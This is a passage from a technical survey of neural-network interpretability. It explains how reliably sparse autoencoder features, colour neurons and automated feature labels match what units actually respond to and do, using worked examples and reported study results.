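A watermelon feature illustrates the method. The example texts all mention watermelon but otherwise have little in common, and include a sorbet recipe, a $600 fruit and an eating competition. If the feature fired on only seven of ten such new texts, its sensitivity would be 70%, regardless of how the feature was labeled. In early trials, the researchers also gave a machine-written label to the model that wrote the new texts, but those texts then activated the features less often, apparently because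 some labels were too general.

The main sample came from a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about a million features. Most of the features tested had high sensitivity, but of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. These features are the most likely to mislead someone, because a label score of 0.9 would normally be a good reason to trust a label. Across all the tested features, the correlation between sensitivity and label score was only 0.24.

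Ten texts give a coarse measurement. If the texts were independent, a feature that really fires on 80% of suitable texts would score 50% or less about 3% of the time, so a few of the 82 may have scored that low by chance. It would score 20% or less only about once in 13,000 times, so chance is a poor explanation for the 23.

A more serious worry is that GPT-4.1-mini wrote unsuitable texts. People checked this by comparing individual texts with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. They saw 62 new texts that had failed to activate the feature, 24 real texts that had activated it, and 16 texts written for other features. They judged 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the real texts indistinguishable from the examples. Only one failed text seemed unrelated to the examples, while all the texts written for other features seemed unrelated or only weakly related.

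This is good evidence that most of the failures were real, although the sample of real texts is too small for a precise comparison and the study's authors did at least some of the rating. People also can't see every difference that affects a model. In about 30% of the new texts, five or fewer tokens came before the place where the feature should have fired, and features failed somewhat more often in these texts. Of the eight features with a label score above 0.9 and a sensitivity of zero, three may have failed because of this short lead-in.

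The results also cover only 2,061 of the 10,000 features that Tian, Tian and Hu sampled. They excluded very rare features, and features that often stopped firing when a text was cut to ten tokens on either side of the firing token. The features they kept are more common and probably simpler than average, so the 6% figure may not apply to the ones they excluded.

Larger autoencoders had lower average sensitivity. In Gemma Scope, it was 0.92 to 0.94 for autoencoders with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. The filter complicates this comparison because it removed 51% of the features in the smaller group and 79% in the larger. But the trend remained with different filter cutoffs and after adjusting for how often features fire. It also appeared in seven kinds of autoencoder trained on Gemma and Pythia models.

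Absorption would produce this trend, but the study doesn't show how much of the trend it explains. Features in larger autoencoders may also respond to narrower things, which 15 examples can't always convey. If a feature fired on watermelon only as an ingredient, and a few of its examples seemed to be about something else, the writing model could easily produce a text about growing watermelons, and a person might well accept that text too. The feature would then be narrower than it looked, with no arbitrary exceptions, but someone relying on it to catch every mention of watermelon would still miss some.

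### Matryoshka autoencoders

Absorption does not reduce an ordinary autoencoder's accuracy, because the combined feature makes up for the silence of the general one. Bussmann and colleagues changed the training to penalise this silence. Their *Matryoshka* autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its features in a fixed order and rebuilds the input several times, using only the first few features, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full set. On Gemma 2 2B, the groups had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features. Training minimises the sum of the errors from all five attempts.

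In the "short" example, suppose the smallest group contains the general feature for p but nothing for "short". If the general feature fires on p + c, the group's squared error is 1, because only c is missing. If it stays silent, the error is 2, and the combined feature can't make up the difference because it isn't in the group. General features that apply to many inputs tend to end up in the small groups, since those groups have to rebuild everything with few features.

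The method worked well on the first-letter test. With about 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary autoencoder of the same size. It used one feature per letter on average, while the ordinary one used three. In the model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 features had separate features for Lily and Sue and still had a female-name feature that fired on female names without exception.

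The Matryoshka autoencoder had modest drawbacks. It explained 70% of the variance in the model's activations, compared with 72% for the ordinary autoencoder, and took about 50% longer to train. Its features were about as easy for a language model to label as the ordinary autoencoder's.

*Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a less obvious drawback. An autoencoder with too few features tends to blend things that occur together, and each inner group of a Matryoshka autoencoder is such an autoencoder. Suppose again that the smallest group has a feature for p but none for c, and that c is present in a tenth of p's cases. If the feature's activation is always 1, the direction with the lowest average squared error is p + 0.1c rather than p. The S feature would then add a little of "short" to the reconstruction of every word beginning with S.

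Giving the inner groups less weight in training reduces the blending, but too little weight brings absorption back. In *Feature Hedging*, a multiplier of about 0.75 gave better results on several benchmarks than either an ordinary autoencoder or a standard Matryoshka one, and still did well on absorption.

Matryoshka training hasn't solved the wider problem of sensitivity. Tian, Tian and Hu included Matryoshka autoencoders among the seven kinds they tested, and their average sensitivity also declined as they grew. The results were too noisy to show whether Matryoshka autoencoders were more sensitive than other kinds of the same size. *C²R* (2026), a later remedy, attributes both splitting and absorption to sparsity rules that are applied to each input separately. It adds a penalty that encourages consistent use of features across inputs, and reports significantly less of both problems without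 a loss in reconstruction.

### Scoring autoencoders against known features

*SynthSAEBench*, the benchmark with known true features, generates its artificial data from 16,384 features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. About two thirds of them belong to trees in which a specific feature can occur only if a more general one is present, the condition that produces absorption. Other features tend to occur together but don't require each other. The benchmark's autoencoders have only 4,096 features because real autoencoders probably also have fewer features than the models they are trained on.

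Allowing more active features per input increased sensitivity but reduced specificity, as Chanin and colleagues had found for first letters, and no setting avoided this trade-off. The best autoencoder, a Matryoshka autoencoder, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Probes trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974, with a specificity of 98.0% and a sensitivity of 96.8%. The information was therefore in the data, but the autoencoders did not fully separate it.

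The probes had an advantage because they learned from labelled examples, which the autoencoders were not given. The researchers also tested the probes on the 4,096 most common true features, which aren't necessarily the ones the autoencoders found. Some gap between the two scores is therefore unsurprising. It is more telling that the autoencoders fell short on data made to suit them, in which every feature is a single direction.

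Better reconstruction didn't guarantee better features either. The matching pursuit autoencoder, which picks its active features one at a time, reconstructed the inputs more accurately than any other type tested, but its features were poor detectors of the true ones. When the researchers packed the true features into fewer dimensions, the autoencoder's reconstruction improved while its features got worse, which suggests that it was exploiting accidental overlaps between directions.

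The exact scores probably won't carry over to language models. The benchmark's designers had to guess how many features a real model has, how strongly they are related and how much their directions overlap. Real models may also contain structure that the artificial data leaves out.

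## A Python docstring feature: what weak activations respond to

A partly absorbed feature fires weakly on text that fits its label, but many features also fire weakly on text that doesn't fit their label at all. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes one such feature in SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters. Activations in the top 70% of the feature's range occur inside Python docstrings, which are notes that explain what a piece of code does. Weaker activations occur in a wide variety of text unrelated to code.

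If each tenth covers an equal part of the activation range rather than an equal number of firings, most firings could be on unrelated text, since weak activations usually outnumber strong ones. By contrast, even the weakest firings of the Arabic-script feature were on Arabic far more often than chance would predict.

### Three explanations of weak firing

The learned direction may be slightly wrong. Suppose the model represents docstrings along the direction (1, 0) and cooking along (0, 1), but the encoder measures along (0.98, 0.2). A docstring of strength 5 gives an activation of 4.9, and a recipe of strength 5 gives an activation of 1. Better training could correct this error.

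Interference from superposition can produce the same activation even if the direction is right. If the cookery direction has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the docstring direction, a recipe of strength 5 again gives an activation of 1. The encoder can reduce this interference by tilting away from cookery, but it may then tilt towards something else. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* reports a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder weights and its direction, so this tilting seems to be common.

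The exact value may also carry information. An autoencoder's training rewards accurate reconstruction, regardless of how people label the features. Suppose the other active features reconstruct the network's activations on a recipe perfectly, except for an error of 0.5 along the docstring direction. Setting the docstring feature to 0.5 removes the error, but this weak activation would mislead anyone relying on the feature's label.

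If weak activations are mostly errors or interference, removing them should do little harm, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* did report that setting them to zero barely affected reconstruction. If they carry information, removing them should make reconstruction worse unless the information goes somewhere else.

### Features that can only be 0 or 1

Quirke and colleagues tested this by training autoencoders whose features can only be 0 or 1. Such a feature can't make the small correction in the recipe example, because switching it on would change the leftover from 0.5 to −0.5, which is just as large.

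They did the same with *transcoders*, which predict a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input. Most of their results are for a version that also has a direct linear path from input to output. For each token, the transcoder keeps the *k* features with the highest values and replaces every positive value with 1. The step from 0 to 1 is flat on both sides, so its slope can't show how to adjust the weights. During training, the researchers used the slope of a smooth curve instead.

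The researchers used detection and fuzzing to score the labels of 100 features in each of four layers, with Llama 3.1 as both labeller and judge. For each feature, they used 50 texts that activated it and 50 random texts that didn't. In the 135-million-parameter model, the labels of 0/1 features scored at least as well as those of ordinary features in every layer and at every setting of *k*. But replacing a layer's output with the 0/1 version worsened the language model's predictions more than replacing it with the ordinary version did.

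Some of the new features also fired very often. In layer 9, the most frequent 0/1 feature fired on more than half of all tokens, while no ordinary feature fired on more than 10%. One of these frequent features fired throughout passages about dieting, a cyclone and the visitor centre at the US Capitol, with no apparent pattern.

A plain average hides such features because there are so few of them. Suppose a transcoder has 10,000 features, with 32 active on each token. Ten features fire on half of all tokens and have a label score of 0.5, and the rest score 0.9. The plain average is 0.8996. But the ten frequent features fill an average of 5 of the 32 places, so weighting each score by how often the feature fires gives

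(5 × 0.5 + 27 × 0.9) ÷ 32 ≈ 0.84.

The plain average suits a researcher who picks a feature at random to study, while the weighted average is better for explaining what is active on a particular token. On the weighted average, the 0/1 features lost their advantage and often scored slightly worse than ordinary features.

The result was different in a larger model with 1.7 billion parameters, where the 0/1 features kept their lead after weighting, scoring 0.80 against 0.66 on fuzzing and 0.70 against 0.67 on detection. Quirke and colleagues ran this comparison only once, so it may be a fluke, but it is a reason not to generalize from the smaller model.

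Being strictly on or off also doesn't make a feature sensitive. One 0/1 feature with perfect label scores fired on words such as "search", "looking" and "quest", but was silent on several other uses of the same words, including one "Search" in a list of book titles. The test didn't reveal this because it used random silent texts instead of hard negatives.

### Moving the mixed meanings elsewhere

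Quirke and colleagues suggest that the information usually stored in weak activations moved into the very frequent features. On this view, polysemanticity can't be fully removed, because preventing it in one place makes it appear in another. They suspect this is true of neural networks in general but say they can't prove it.

The evidence fits their suggestion, but they did not trace any specific information from the weak activations of one transcoder to the frequent features of another. The frequent features could also come from splitting up a single graded quantity, without any unrelated meanings moving between features. Suppose a model tracks a quantity that takes the values 0 to 7 equally often, such as a rough position in a sentence. An ordinary feature can represent it with one graded activation, or three 0/1 features can represent it as binary digits worth 4, 2 and 1, so that 5 is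 4 + 1. Each of the three then fires half the time, and the one worth 1 fires at positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, a pattern that few people would recognise.

Training difficulties may have contributed too, since some of the transcoders had many features that never fired. The hard-to-label features still affect the model. The researchers sorted the 0/1 features of one layer into groups by label score, with about the same number of firings in each group, then removed one group at a time. All but two groups had the same effect on the model's loss when removed. Removing those two, which had very high label scores, did more damage.

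Quirke and colleagues don't recommend 0/1 features for most purposes. They suggest that future autoencoders could mix 0/1 and graded features, since some concepts are a matter of degree and others are not. A 0/1 feature seems sensible for concepts like the docstring one, because a token is either inside a docstring or outside it.

### How an autoencoder decides what counts as on

Most recent autoencoders allow graded activations but cut off the weakest ones. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced a version called JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold, θ. If z is the encoder's raw value for a feature, the activation is

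z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise.

ReLU, the older rule, uses zero as the cutoff for every feature. Suppose a feature's raw value is about 6 when its concept is present and varies between −1 and 1 when it is absent. With ReLU, the feature fires weakly on about half of the unrelated inputs. Subtracting 1 from every raw value would prevent this but would also reduce the correct activations from about 6 to about 5. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 removes the weak firings and leaves the correct activations at about 6.

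Training sets the thresholds by minimising the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty of λ for each active feature. In the simplest case, where a feature's value is accurate and the other features account for everything else, dropping an activation of size a adds a² to the error and reduces the penalty by λ. Keeping the activation lowers the total only if a is greater than √λ, so with λ at 4 the threshold would settle near 2. The threshold depends on how much an activation helps the reconstruction, and may have little to do with where the text stops fitting the label.

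Quirke and colleagues used the TopK rule, which keeps the *k* highest raw values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the cutoff varies from token to token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied this rule to models including GPT-4. A feature with a raw value of 3 fires if the cutoff is 2.9 but not if it is 3.1, so a feature may fail to fire only because others had higher values. On text with few strong features, a very weak activation may still be among the top *k*. This could be one reason the docstring feature, which came from a TopK transcoder, fired on so much unrelated text.

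Even so, TopK seems to produce fewer stray firings than ReLU. Gao and colleagues described features in GPT-2 small with automatically generated token patterns. For TopK features, the patterns predicted more than 1.5 times as large a share of the firings as they did for ReLU features, and were only slightly more likely to predict a firing that did not happen.

It is less clear whether the choice of cutoff affects how readable the average feature is. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had five people rate 405 features from JumpReLU, TopK and a third type called Gated in a blind test, and found no clear difference between the three types. But all three have some kind of cutoff, so the comparison can't show how much a cutoff helps.

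JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders also had more features that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated autoencoders did. These frequent features tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up at most about 80 of the 131,072 features in an autoencoder.

### What happens near the cutoff when the wording changes

A feature just above the cutoff can switch off after a small change to the text. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when a text is reworded. They had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts, checked by hand that the meaning was the same, and ran both versions through GPT-2 small. Their main autoencoder had 12,288 features and kept the 128 most active.

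For each feature selected on an original text, they measured how far its raw value was above the cutoff. They divided these cases into eight equal groups and checked which features dropped out on the paraphrase. In the table, rank 1 is the highest raw value.

| Distance above the cutoff | Average rank, original | Average rank, paraphrase | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.16 | 120 | 156 | 94.1% |
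| 0.16 to 0.34 | 104 | 133 | 89.6% |
| 0.34 to 0.56 | 88 | 120 | 83.0% |
| 0.56 to 0.88 | 72 | 99 | 67.7% |
| 0.88 to 1.31 | 56 | 80 | 44.7% |
| 1.31 to 2.10 | 41 | 57 | 20.3% |
| 2.10 to 4.47 | 26 | 38 | 8.0% |
| Above 4.47 | 10 | 13 | 0.6% |

With any cutoff, the cases nearest to it are the easiest to lose, so the trend is expected. If rewording were as likely to raise a feature's value as to lower it, features right at the cutoff would drop out about half the time. They dropped out 94.1% of the time, which suggests that most of them had been selected because of the particular wording. For example, one feature ranked 128th, the last place, on a sentence about a band whose music "transcends language". It fell to 155th when the paraphrase said that the band "surpasses language barriers".

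The 94.1% may be too high for features that actually fire. TopK can select a feature whose raw value is negative, and the autoencoder then sets its activation to zero. The eight groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the study's 295 pairs of texts, so they seem to include selected features that never fired. A check on a JumpReLU autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B avoided this problem and showed a similar but milder trend. The dropout rate was 61.8% for the tenth of cases nearest the threshold and 1.5% for the tenth farthest from it.

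The method may also exaggerate how many features are near the cutoff. The autoencoder was trained on single tokens, but Huang and colleagues tested it on the model's internal values averaged over a whole text. A feature that would have an activation of 8 on one token of a 40-token text adds only about 0.2 to the average. Some dropouts are also correct, since a feature for a particular word should stop activating when the paraphrase replaces that word.

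### The cost of more active features

Huang and colleagues then varied the size of the autoencoder and the number of features it could keep active. They measured sensitivity as the share of cases in which a feature that fired on the original text also fired on the paraphrase. For rare features, average sensitivity fell from 64.5% with 32 active features to 49.7% with 128, while the reconstruction became more accurate. Increasing the total number of features from 3,072 to 12,288 changed sensitivity by only about 2 percentage points.

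"Rare" here means firing on 0.5 to 5% of tokens. A feature as rare as the Arabic-script one would have been too rare to count. About 74% of the features that fired at all in the main autoencoder were below the 0.5% limit, and the study provides little evidence about them.

The loss does not necessarily contradict Chanin and colleagues' finding that first-letter features became more sensitive when more features could be active, because the two studies measure different things. Chanin and colleagues counted how many words starting with a letter made its feature fire. Huang and colleagues counted only cases in which a feature had already fired, and a larger *k* adds many weak firings to that count. Suppose 32 strong firings recur after a paraphrase 80% of the time, and raising *k* to 128 adds 96 weak ones that recur 40% of the time. Average sensitivity falls to 50%, although none of the original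 32 has become less reliable. The added weak firings probably account for part of the 14.8-point loss.

To make features more stable, Huang and colleagues added a penalty to the autoencoder's training. For each feature that fires on an original text, the penalty increases if the feature's raw value on the paraphrase isn't at least slightly higher than those of the eight features just below the cutoff. On 856 new texts with two paraphrases each, the sensitivity of rare features rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. A simpler penalty, which widened the gap at the cutoff for every text, quadrupled the reconstruction error and reduced sensitivity.

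The repair worked less well in other models. It raised sensitivity by 1.7 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where sensitivity was already 93%, and lowered it by 0.8 points in Gemma 2 9B. Part of the gain in GPT-2 may come from features firing more readily on everything. In a separate check, the share of firings that survived a paraphrase of the same text rose by 6.5 points, but the share that survived a paraphrase of a different text rose by 5.5 points. The repaired features were therefore only slightly better at distinguishing the right paraphrase from a wrong one.

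### Features that fire on much of the text

A unit that fires sparsely and decisively is easy to read, but a unit can have a definite role without firing that way. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses Gemma 2 2B to study *dense* features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. Many researchers had suspected that these features were a by-product of autoencoder training.

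To test this, they removed the directions of the dense features from one layer's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder had almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of the same number of sparser features, dense features appeared as before. This is good evidence that dense features reflect something in the language model itself.

Many of these features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A feature's activation can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. For each feature, Sun and colleagues looked for another with opposite encoder weights and an opposite direction, and multiplied the two cosine similarities to get a score. Similarities of −0.95 and −0.97, for example, give a score of about 0.92. Most features that fired on over 30% of tokens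 scored above 0.9. Someone who labelled the two features in a pair separately could easily miss that they represent a single quantity.

Some dense features have roles that are easy to describe. In early layers, some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, much like Karpathy and colleagues' line-length cell. Others distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in", though not very accurately. Near the output, Sun and colleagues found features that affect the first letter of the next token. One fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens whose probability it affects most start with R. The contexts where it fires would be a poor guide to this on their own, because the R is in a word the model has not yet produced.

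The contexts did not help explain another pair. Its activation closely followed the model's uncertainty about the next token, and removing the pair made the model more confident. This effect shrank when the researchers froze a later step that rescales the model's internal values, which suggests that the pair adjusts the model's confidence through that step.

A few dense features seem to keep the same role across texts while the subject they respond to changes. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering the model with either feature moved its writing towards the subject that feature matched in that text. A language model then judged which of the two features each piece of writing fitted better. It failed to pick one in 4.3% of cases when given examples from the same text, and in 71.1%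 when given examples from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that the pair marks which of the current topics is active, although they can't rule out a general property that nobody has recognised. If they are right, any label that names a subject will be wrong for most texts.

They could explain fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparser ones. The retraining experiment doesn't settle this, because it removed all the dense directions together. Dense features are often active at the same time, so an autoencoder could rebuild two real quantities, such as position and uncertainty, from two features that each respond to a mixture of both.

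## Colour-selective neurons: whether the network uses a unit as its name says

A unit can detect something reliably even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. For example, a neuron in an image network might be positive when a picture contains red and zero otherwise. If all its onward connections have weights near zero, the network's output will be the same whether the neuron fires or not. "Red" would still accurately describe when the neuron fires, but it would be wrong to say that the neuron helps the network recognise strawberries.

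Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate three kinds of claim: that two things occur together, that changing one changes the other, and that a particular output would have been different if a particular activation had been different. A label that predicts when a unit fires supports only the weakest claim, that the activation and the named context occur together. Their running example is a set of activations that predicts whether a language model will refuse a request. An earlier layer might encode something else that causes both the activations and the refusal, in which case changing the activations would not change the answer.

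### Five colour neurons

Colour suits this kind of question because a researcher can change it while leaving shapes alone, much as Karne changed the script of Serbian text without changing the words. In 2017, *Color Representation in CNNs* used a method from physiology to measure how selective individual neurons in an image network were for colour. *Color for object recognition* (2021) tested three older networks. It took the photograph patches that most activated each unit, divided them into regions by colour, and varied the hue and strength of colour in each region. This shows whether the unit responds to the colour itself or to an object that usually has that colour.

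*A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models* (2026) sets three criteria for claims about what a unit does: completeness, falsifiability and relevance. Roughly, a complete label covers everything the unit responds to, a falsifiable one makes predictions an experiment could prove wrong, and a relevant one describes something that matters to the network's output. Researchers had reported colour-selective neurons for years, but had not held their claims to explicit standards like these together.

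The study combines four kinds of test, which make up for each other's weaknesses. Synthetic images can isolate colour, but a network trained on photographs may respond to them oddly. Natural photographs avoid this problem, but red often appears in them with particular objects, such as strawberries and fire engines. Changing the input, for example by recolouring a strawberry blue, separates the colour from the object. None of these tests shows that the network uses the neuron, so the study also ablates it.

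Five units met all three criteria. They came from ResNet50, an image network of an older design, and two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32. The study describes their responses as excitatory, bimodal or inhibitory. An inhibitory unit would be hard to name in the usual way, from its top activating examples. If green in a picture lowers its activation, those examples could show almost anything that isn't green.

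This is good evidence against the view that nobody can rigorously understand a single neuron. But five units from networks with many thousands can't show how common such neurons are, and colour is probably an easy case. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) found that colours were the most important concepts in the early layers of ResNet50, while objects and more complicated concepts appeared towards the end of the network. A unit for "kitchen" would be much harder to test, because no simple edit removes the kitchen from a photograph without changing the rest.

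A relevance test would also be useful for other researchers' claims about colour. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) investigated why CLIP has difficulty with colour and found many neurons selective for text and fewer "multi-modal color neurons". It suggested that the colour neurons could be the key to understanding colour properly. That is a reasonable guess, but the neurons' selectivity alone doesn't establish it.

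### Older doubts about selective neurons

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues ablated neurons in image classifiers and found that a neuron's selectivity for one class was a poor guide to how much the network depended on it. A common measure of class selectivity is

(highest − rest) ÷ (highest + rest),

where "highest" is the neuron's average activation on the class that excites it most, and "rest" is its average on all the other classes. A neuron that averages 6 on Labradors and 2 on everything else scores 0.5.

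Meta AI (2020) noted that studies of whether selective neurons matter had reached conflicting results. The results may conflict because the answer depends on what one measures. Suppose a network distinguishes 1,000 equally common classes, and ablating its Labrador neuron lowers accuracy on Labradors from 80% to 30%. Overall accuracy falls by 0.05 percentage points, so the neuron would look useless to anyone who measured only overall accuracy.

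Ablation also can't show whether a network needed selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos, whose work Meta AI describes, therefore controlled selectivity during training. They trained image classifiers to minimise, in essence,

classification error − α × average class selectivity.

Training rewards selective neurons when α is positive and penalises them when it is negative. Penalising selectivity had little effect on performance and sometimes improved it, while rewarding it made performance significantly worse. The less selective networks also performed better on blurred and noisy pictures, but were easier to fool with deliberately manipulated ones.

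These results show that an image network can do without class-selective neurons, but not that an ordinary network doesn't use the ones it has. Meta AI recommends studying how large groups of neurons work together, and cautions against treating single neurons as the key to explaining how a network functions. The experiment supports that caution, because the less selective networks must still have represented the classes somehow.

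Class selectivity is also a narrow measure of whether a neuron can be named. A neuron that fires on anything red would score low, since red things belong to many classes. Penalising class selectivity could therefore leave colour neurons largely intact. The damage from rewarding selectivity fits the superposition hypothesis but doesn't prove it, and the same is true of the weaker performance of SoLU networks without layer normalisation.

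A selective neuron's label can still be right even if the network performs just as well without the neuron. A neuron that fires on Labradors and nothing else has 100% specificity either way. Similarly, a classifier did almost as well without the sentiment neuron. Researchers had also found units that seemed to detect how many items were in a picture, and many thought that the network represented number through these units. *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) kept only the units most relevant to behaviour and found that the number detectors were not critical to the network's overall representation of number.

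A unit's effect on the network's answer can even be the opposite of what its name suggests. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) examined a vision transformer layer by layer. In deeper layers, the activations reflected the picture's class better, but the most strongly activating features became inhibitory, meaning they pushed the network away from the correct class. Other components did more to produce the right answer. Someone who labelled a late feature from its top pictures could therefore name the class correctly but be wrong about the feature's effect on the answer.

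### Labels based on what a feature does

A unit's effect is easier to describe in language models because the output is a list of scores for known tokens. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of collecting evidence for a label.

- **Firing contexts.** The labelling model sees texts on which the unit fires strongly, as in the usual method.
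- **Vocabulary projection.** The researchers multiply the unit's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final internal values into token scores. The labelling model sees the 50 tokens the unit promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most.
- **Token change.** The researchers run 32 random snippets through the model with and without the unit held at a high value. The labelling model sees the tokens whose scores changed most.

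Projection needs only one matrix multiplication. Suppose a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the matrix has (1, 1) for the token "war" and (1, −1) for "tea". Ignoring a rescaling step, each unit of activation adds 1.4 to the score for "war" and subtracts 0.2 from the score for "tea". Projection leaves out the feature's effects through later layers, which the token-change method includes.

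The researchers sampled thousands of features and neurons from four language models and tested each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The label passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, a judge saw three sets of text that the model being studied had written while a feature was held at a high value, one set for the labelled feature and two for random features. The label passed if the judge matched it to the right set, which would happen a third of the time by guessing.

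Labels written from firing contexts usually did better on the input test, and labels written from effects did better on the output test, often by large margins. For features from the residual stream of Gemma 2, labels from firing contexts passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for vocabulary projection and 54.9% for token change. Labels written from several kinds of evidence did best overall. These results agree with Huang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4's labels were a poor guide to which neurons to change.

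The input test is lenient, however. A label passes even if the feature fires on only one of the five sentences that fit it, as long as the feature is silent on the five that don't. A pass therefore shows only that the label is at least partly right.

In one of the examples, a feature fired mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but amplifying it promoted the idea of war. Together, these suggest a feature for war in a social or commercial sense, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A label based only on the feature's inputs or only on its effect would have been misleading. Someone who relied on the label "business competition" to steer the model could have been surprised to see it move toward war.

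### How often the two kinds of label agree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that labels based on effects were often more abstract versions of the labels based on firing contexts, so many pairs agree only loosely. The input test measures this agreement indirectly, by checking how well a label based on effects predicts firing. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, labels based on firing contexts passed 85.6% of the time, while labels based on effects passed 71.2% of the time when made by vocabulary projection and 74% when made by token change. An unrelated label would pass about half the time. Measured above that level, the labels based on effects did about 60 to 70% as well as those based on firing contexts, which suggests substantial but far from complete agreement.

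The answer also depends on the layer. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked for features with an obvious connection to particular tokens, using only the weights of the model and the autoencoder. They multiplied each feature's encoder weights by the model's input vectors for tokens to find which tokens should switch it on. They also projected the feature's direction onto the output vocabulary to find which tokens it promotes. A feature passed if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. One feature that passed promotes "your" and its equivalents in several languages, and another promotes words such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

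In Llama 3.1 8B, hardly any features in the first layers had a clear group of output tokens, but over half did in the last layer. Clear groups of input tokens were very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model, so few features in any layer could have had clear token labels of both kinds. This pattern makes sense if early features mostly recognise the current word and late features mostly predict the next one. It also means that when the two labels match poorly, neither is necessarily wrong.

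In Gemma 2, which uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, the share of features with a clear group of output tokens was high in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again at the end. Averaged across layers, it was 24% in the 2-billion-parameter model and 26% in the 9-billion-parameter model. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each of the three cutoffs at the median of one layer, so no more than half the features in that layer could pass, and only an eighth would have passed if the three measures had been independent. The changes from layer to layer are more informative than the averages, and those changes stayed similar when Liu and Deng moved the cutoffs.

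Liu and Deng also report an agreement score of 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This score measures how often their automatic rule and a language model agreed about whether a list of tokens formed a coherent group, not how often labels from contexts agreed with labels from effects.

To check that the predicted effects were real, they ablated 100 passing features per layer, each on the text that activated it most. They compared each with a failing feature from the same layer that fired at the same position and had a direction of the same effective size. Across 16 sets of comparisons, removing the passing feature changed the relevant token's score more in 88 to 100% of pairs. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the failing feature. Much of this could be expected from the weights, but later layers could have cancelled the effect and evidently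 did not. The earlier ablation of the Arabic-script feature was a similar check on a single case.

A feature that fails the token test may still have a precise function. For instance, it can change which earlier words the next layer attends to without directly promoting any token, and a label based on tokens would not describe this effect.

### The features that do the most damage

Removing features one at a time to find the ones that matter most to a model can select features with no useful label, as Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK autoencoders on several language models and ranked the features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each to zero. For eight of the models, they compared labels for the 100 most damaging features with labels for 100 features picked at random.

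They scored the labels with a form of detection, using separate language models as labeller and judge. The score is the chance that the judge rates a text on which the unit fires above one on which it doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the results with Qwen2.5-32B as labeller and Mistral Small as judge. The last column is for autoencoders trained with a correction.

| Model | Most damaging | Random | Most damaging, corrected |
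|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470 | 0.753 | 0.727 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.566 | 0.723 | 0.737 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.551 | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.568 | 0.812 | 0.757 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.521 | 0.789 | 0.722 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.835 | 0.819 | 0.742 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.800 | 0.832 | 0.760 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.761 | 0.833 | 0.768 |

In the first five models, labels for the most damaging features were close to useless. This depended partly on which language model wrote the labels and which judged them. When the two swapped roles, the GPT-2 score for the most damaging features rose to 0.665, only 0.049 below the score for random features. The gap was smaller after the swap but remained in all five models.

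The cause is a small number of extremely large values, called *massive activations*, that language models produce at certain tokens, often the first token of a text. Because of them, 70 to 99.9% of the variation in the middle layers lies along a single direction. An autoencoder has to reproduce this direction accurately, but it can do so in many ways. For example, it can rebuild the value (10, 0) from one feature with the direction (1, 0) at an activation of 10. It can also use two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at 6.25, because their second coordinates cancel. If a researcher removes one of the two, the result is (5, 3.75), with a large error in a coordinate that should be zero, so the removed feature looks very important only because the other feature is still there.

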